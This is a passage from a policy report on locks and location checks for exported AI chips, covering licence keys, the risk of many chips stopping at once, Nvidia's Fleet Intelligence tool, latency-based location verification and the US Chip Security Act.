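Sharing the keys among several governments is meant to spare buyers from having to trust any one of them. This could suit a treaty, in which each country accepts limits because the others do too, but it does not suit export controls, since the United States would hardly give China a say over a lock intended to keep chips from Chinese users. Countries without a key would still depend on those that had one. Ansari expects many states that import chips to reject such remote control, and notes that the IAEA works with countries' consent and cannot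 shut down their nuclear facilities from a distance.

Shared keys would also be hard to operate. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. Each government whose approval the chips require would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review these individually, so each government would have to automate its approvals. A thief could then try to take over the automated systems instead of stealing the keys. Longer licences would reduce the number of signatures but would not remove this weakness.

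### Many chips stopping at once

A mistaken phone lock usually affects one person, whereas a single event could stop all the chips that depend on one issuer. Petrie considers two such events, the destruction of every copy of the signing key and a break in the connection between the chips and the issuer.

The length of the licences determines how quickly the damage spreads. Suppose an issuer serves a million chips with seven-day licences and spreads the renewal dates evenly. If it suddenly stops issuing licences, and no owner has renewed early, about 143,000 chips stop on the first day and the rest within a week. With 28-day licences, only about 36,000 stop on the first day, and engineers have more time to restore the service. But a chip that the issuer wants to stop could keep running for up to 28 days.

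If the chips used Petrie's separate blocks, each block's allowance would return to zero when the power went off, so longer licences would not help after a power cut. A data centre would need new licences for all its chips before it could resume work. If the same emergency had cut its communications, the chips might stay off long after the electricity returned. Petrie suggests satellite links as one way to deliver licences in an emergency.

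Someone who stole the licence key could run chips without permission but could not use the key to turn them off. A stolen firmware key is more dangerous, because the thief could sign an update that disables every chip it is installed on.

Replacing a stolen licence key could stop chips from working. If the matching public key is in firmware, the maker can change it with an update, but chips that miss the update will reject the new licences and stop. If the public key is part of the circuit, nobody can change it, and the only complete remedy is to replace the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the possible need to replace insecure chips as one of the main disadvantages of relying on chips' built-in security.

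A faulty update could stop many chips even without an attack. Owners of ordinary computers can often go back to an earlier version, but rollback protection is designed to prevent this, and the module that CNAS proposes would block a chip without current firmware. The chips' owners would have to wait for a repair. The maker could reduce the risk by sending each update to a small share of chips first and raising the minimum version only after those chips had run without trouble. CNAS recommends that the US government hire experts to attack the mechanisms and offer rewards for reported flaws, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in current AI chips.

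### Buyers who want an unlocked chip

Nvidia warns that compulsory kill switches would damage trust in American technology. The H20 dispute gives this view some support, since a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over its chips even though the company denied that they had any such feature. A denial cannot easily settle the question when outsiders have no simple way to check what a chip contains. But the regulator may also have had political reasons for the summons, so the dispute does not show how much a real lock would reduce sales.

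CNAS argues that well-designed locks could help American firms keep foreign customers. Existing export controls cover whole classes of chips regardless of who uses them, which gives foreign companies a reason to remove American firms from their supply chains. If locks let the government restrict only particular users or uses, it could permit more sales. IFP similarly argues that hardware verification could make it possible to export AI chips widely while keeping guarantees about their use.

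The effect probably depends on what a buyer could get otherwise. A company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip benefits from being allowed to buy a locked one, but a German hospital group that can already buy an unlocked chip would gain nothing from the lock and take on a new risk of computer failure. CNAS's proposed incentive is aimed at sales to buyers who cannot legally get unlocked chips. The US Department of Commerce would promise chip makers better access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features.

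China may move away from American chips with or without a compulsory lock. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the American decision to sell China the H200 helps Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but does not appear to have changed the country's push to develop its own chips. A compulsory lock could still speed up that push by giving Chinese officials a better argument against companies that prefer Nvidia's products.

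Buyers have few alternatives as long as a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. According to Ansari, these were TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as of 2023. CNAS concludes that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to get locks into all leading AI chips. Ansari warns that this concentration could fade in about the time needed to develop the locks and deploy them widely. Ansari also cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow evasion to continue. If locked chips led buyers to invest in other suppliers, governments would lose some of the control over production that they need to require locks.

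## What AI chip makers and lawmakers have put in place

Nvidia now offers software that helps customers show where their AI chips are and that nobody has altered them. The US Congress may soon require exporters to provide similar evidence of location, but neither measure switches a chip off.

Locating a chip, proving that it is genuine and runs firmware its maker approved, and disabling it are separate powers. A regulator with only the first two could find out that a chip had reached a forbidden country, but would need courts, customs officers or the seller to act.

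### Evidence of smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said this happens after computer makers have bought the chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The final users are often not Nvidia's customers, so the company has trouble identifying them.

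Huang has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, because evidence of it encourages Congress to tighten export controls. His admission is therefore good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how many chips are involved. Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

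Most of the individual cases are still allegations. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China, but acknowledged that recent media reports had raised more questions. Nvidia is still investigating.

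Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. These rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

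### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, consists of a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs on each server, and an online service that Nvidia runs. The agent reads the chips' temperature, power use, errors and other measurements and sends them to the service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent is read-only, meaning it changes nothing on the server, and has published its source code so that customers can check this.

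The tool also uses remote attestation to prove a chip's state. The agent sends signed measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built that firmware version and returns a pass or a fail.

The tool runs this check daily, or whenever the customer asks. A failed check would reveal altered or outdated firmware. The check would also make it hard for a smuggler to pass off a cheap processor as a missing AI chip.

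Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not attest to its state. For Hopper chips, the service relies on readings that pass through the owner's server, so a dishonest owner of H100s could probably forge readings for chips that were no longer in the building.

Passing the check does not show where the chip is, because a Blackwell chip's signatures would be just as valid in Shenzhen as in Singapore.

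### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for running data centres. Operators could use it to find overheating chips, keep within their energy budgets and replace parts before they failed. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement. It repeated its August denial that its chips contain kill switches or back doors, and added that they have no hardware tracking technology either.

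The tool became generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It was free and remained optional.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the changes particularly affect Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

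Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is far beyond the prototypes of operating licences, but small compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud. The figure counts only chips that customers had enrolled by the time of the announcement, so it doesn't show how many the new rule will bring in.

The rule applies to only one kind of customer, so a smuggler could buy chips through a company that claims to be another kind, such as a manufacturer with its own data centre. It is also Nvidia's own policy, and unless a law requires the company to keep it, Nvidia could drop it as DJI dropped its no-fly zones.

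The history of Fleet Intelligence gives buyers some reason to worry that a limited feature will grow. Within a year, a voluntary maintenance tool became a requirement for some customers, and Nvidia did not have to change the chips. However, only who has to use the tool and why changed, and its agent still cannot stop a chip.

### What a reply time can show about distance

A verifier can check a chip's claimed location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the verifier sends the message, the signal has travelled at most 300 × t kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away.

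Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a question to a chip and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 750 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice at least 26, because light in optical fibre travels at only about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

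A slow reply is much less informative. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 6,000 kilometres away, or from one in Singapore on a congested network. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method can therefore clear an honest owner with a good connection, but it cannot prove smuggling.

The reply also has to come from the chip itself. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for chips in China. To prevent this, the server sends a nonce, which the chip has to sign with a private key that never leaves it. The computer in Singapore would then have to forward the nonce to China and wait for the signature, which would noticeably lengthen the response time measured by the server.

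Signing the reply also takes time, which makes the location estimate less precise. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign, the honest reply in the example arrives after 25 milliseconds instead of 5. By itself, that delay shows only that the chip is within 3,750 kilometres, which no longer rules out Shenzhen. The server can subtract the usual signing time, but the result is reliable only if a smuggler cannot make the chip sign faster.

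Borders cause a similar difficulty. If a data centre is 100 kilometres from China, a server in the same building would need a chip's reply within about 0.67 milliseconds to rule out that the chip had been moved across the border. Small delays in the network or the chip could make the reply too late. Latency checks are therefore better at detecting a move from Malaysia to China than a move between neighbouring towns across a border.

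It is unclear whether Nvidia uses this method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool assesses location from server readings and communications latency. Nvidia promised location checks when it announced the requirement but did not explain how they work. Its technical introduction to the tool does not mention latency, but describes grouping servers by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. If the tool relied on enrolment alone, it would help an honest company keep its records in order but would not catch one that lied about where its servers were.

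### When a chip stops reporting

An owner can stop a chip from reporting to Fleet Intelligence by removing the software agent or disconnecting the server. The chip keeps working without the reports, which in a lock is called failing open. Nvidia says the software cannot modify a chip's configuration or operation.

Nvidia's announcement sets no penalty for this and no start date for the requirement. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and it could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a provider that could not explain a gap in its reports. That threat would deter a company that wants to stay in business, but not a shell company that has already sent its chips to China and needs no more.

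A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a fault, a repair or a network failure. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are silent for such reasons on an average day. A smuggler who removed 50 would raise the number to 150, which might not attract attention at first. But the smuggled chips would stay silent after repaired ones had come back, so an inspector could ask to see every chip that had been silent for a month. Each chip's identity number would make it hard to show a substitute.

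This makes inspections more efficient than random sampling, because inspectors can go straight to the chips that the owner has to account for. Inspectors would also need sales records from Nvidia and the computer makers, because chips that a smuggler diverted before anyone enrolled them would never appear on the list.

Huang said at the hearing that some customers or countries might not accept the tool, and conceded in the written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. The remedies Huang offered were detection, new compliance staff and more sharing of information with the government, none of which would stop a chip from working once it had reached China.

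### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a condition of exporting AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. In June, the act's sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, which often includes other measures.

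The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo or another country that the Secretary of Commerce names. The rule would cover data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors or chips in the United States.

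Despite its name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The text lists several possibilities:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by exchanging messages with a trusted "landmark" server, using software or firmware
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

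The third of these is the latency method. The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a cloud provider in Germany might only have to file statements while one in Malaysia had to answer messages. The text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Makers could therefore introduce the checks quickly, but would have to build them from security features their chips already have.

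The first requirements would arrive about a year after the Act became law. The dates below assume that this happened on 1 January 2027.

| Latest date | Action by the Commerce Department |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2027 (210 days) | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 28 September 2027 (270 days) | Publishes draft rules |
| 1 January 2028 (one year) | Issues final rules and requires a mechanism on exported chips |
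| 1 January 2029 (two years) | Reports on possible improvements, then again every year for three years |
| January 2031 | Last date for requiring improvements identified in the first of these assessments |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that these periods are far too long, though they are maximums and the department could move faster. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticises the word "periodic" in the audit provision, arguing that inspections should be random or at very short notice because otherwise a company can move things before the inspectors arrive. The wording permits random visits but does not require them. The criticism is sensible, since the smuggler in the Malaysian case reportedly set up a data centre to mislead inspectors.

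Rehman quotes the March version as requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it to the extent consistent with the recommendations in the department's report to Congress, so a cautious report could lead to weak rules. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

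In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra employees at BIS. The estimate excludes the cost of building mechanisms into chips. The office does not count new licence conditions as a separate burden on industry because exporters already need a licence for these chips.

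Ten new employees may not be enough if the rules produce many alerts. The June text lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. If the rules covered a million chips and one in a thousand had an unexplained failure each month, BIS would receive 1,000 reports a month, or 100 for each new employee. Those employees would also have to write the rules, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters.

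### Whether the Act provides for disabling chips

An early version of the Act, the 2025 Senate bill, would have required the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Switching a chip off remotely would be one such method, though the bill called only for studying these methods, not for requiring them.

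The June text moves away from this idea. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The studies it orders are about preventing people from tampering with chips or disabling them, but the Secretary may also study any other appropriate method for preventing "unauthorized use". An operating licence would be one such method.

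The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either, and another clause preserves the government's other powers under export law. An administration that wanted a lock on exported chips might argue that those powers let it require one. The text would not clearly support that argument, and Nvidia would probably challenge it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even a location mechanism could be dangerous. Makers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even disable them. The June text exempts chips in the United States, but those chips might still include the mechanism if makers build a single version for every market, as phone makers did after California's kill-switch law.

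The danger depends heavily on the mechanism's design. An attacker could do less with a read-only agent that the owner can inspect and remove than with firmware that can shut a chip down. Both carry some risk, because any program that reports to an outside server can contain flaws.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking. They never put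 this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is stronger evidence, because the company itself said that its tool lets customers verify the location of their chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. It is now hard for Nvidia to argue that no location check is feasible.

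The association's objection may still be partly right. Nvidia's experience so far comes mainly from customers who chose to install the tool and had no reason to cheat it. It is harder to establish whether a check works against an owner who wants to hide a chip, and an announcement about coverage is not evidence that it does. Smaller chip makers may also lack an attestation service like the one Nvidia had already built for other purposes. The bill allows for some of these difficulties, since a company that could not offer electronic checks might still comply through audits if the Secretary accepted them.

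### The defence bill of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Shepardson and Freifeld expected the House to vote as soon as that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three export measures in the bill and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

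The Act was therefore close to becoming law. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act, a measure on chipmaking equipment in the same bill. They may also have changed the June text of the Chip Security Act, including its clause on kill switches.

McGuire also said that the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would be an ordinary export licence, which is a legal permission, rather than an operating licence that the chip itself checks. A cloud company that gave a Chinese customer access without a licence could face penalties, but its chips would keep running.
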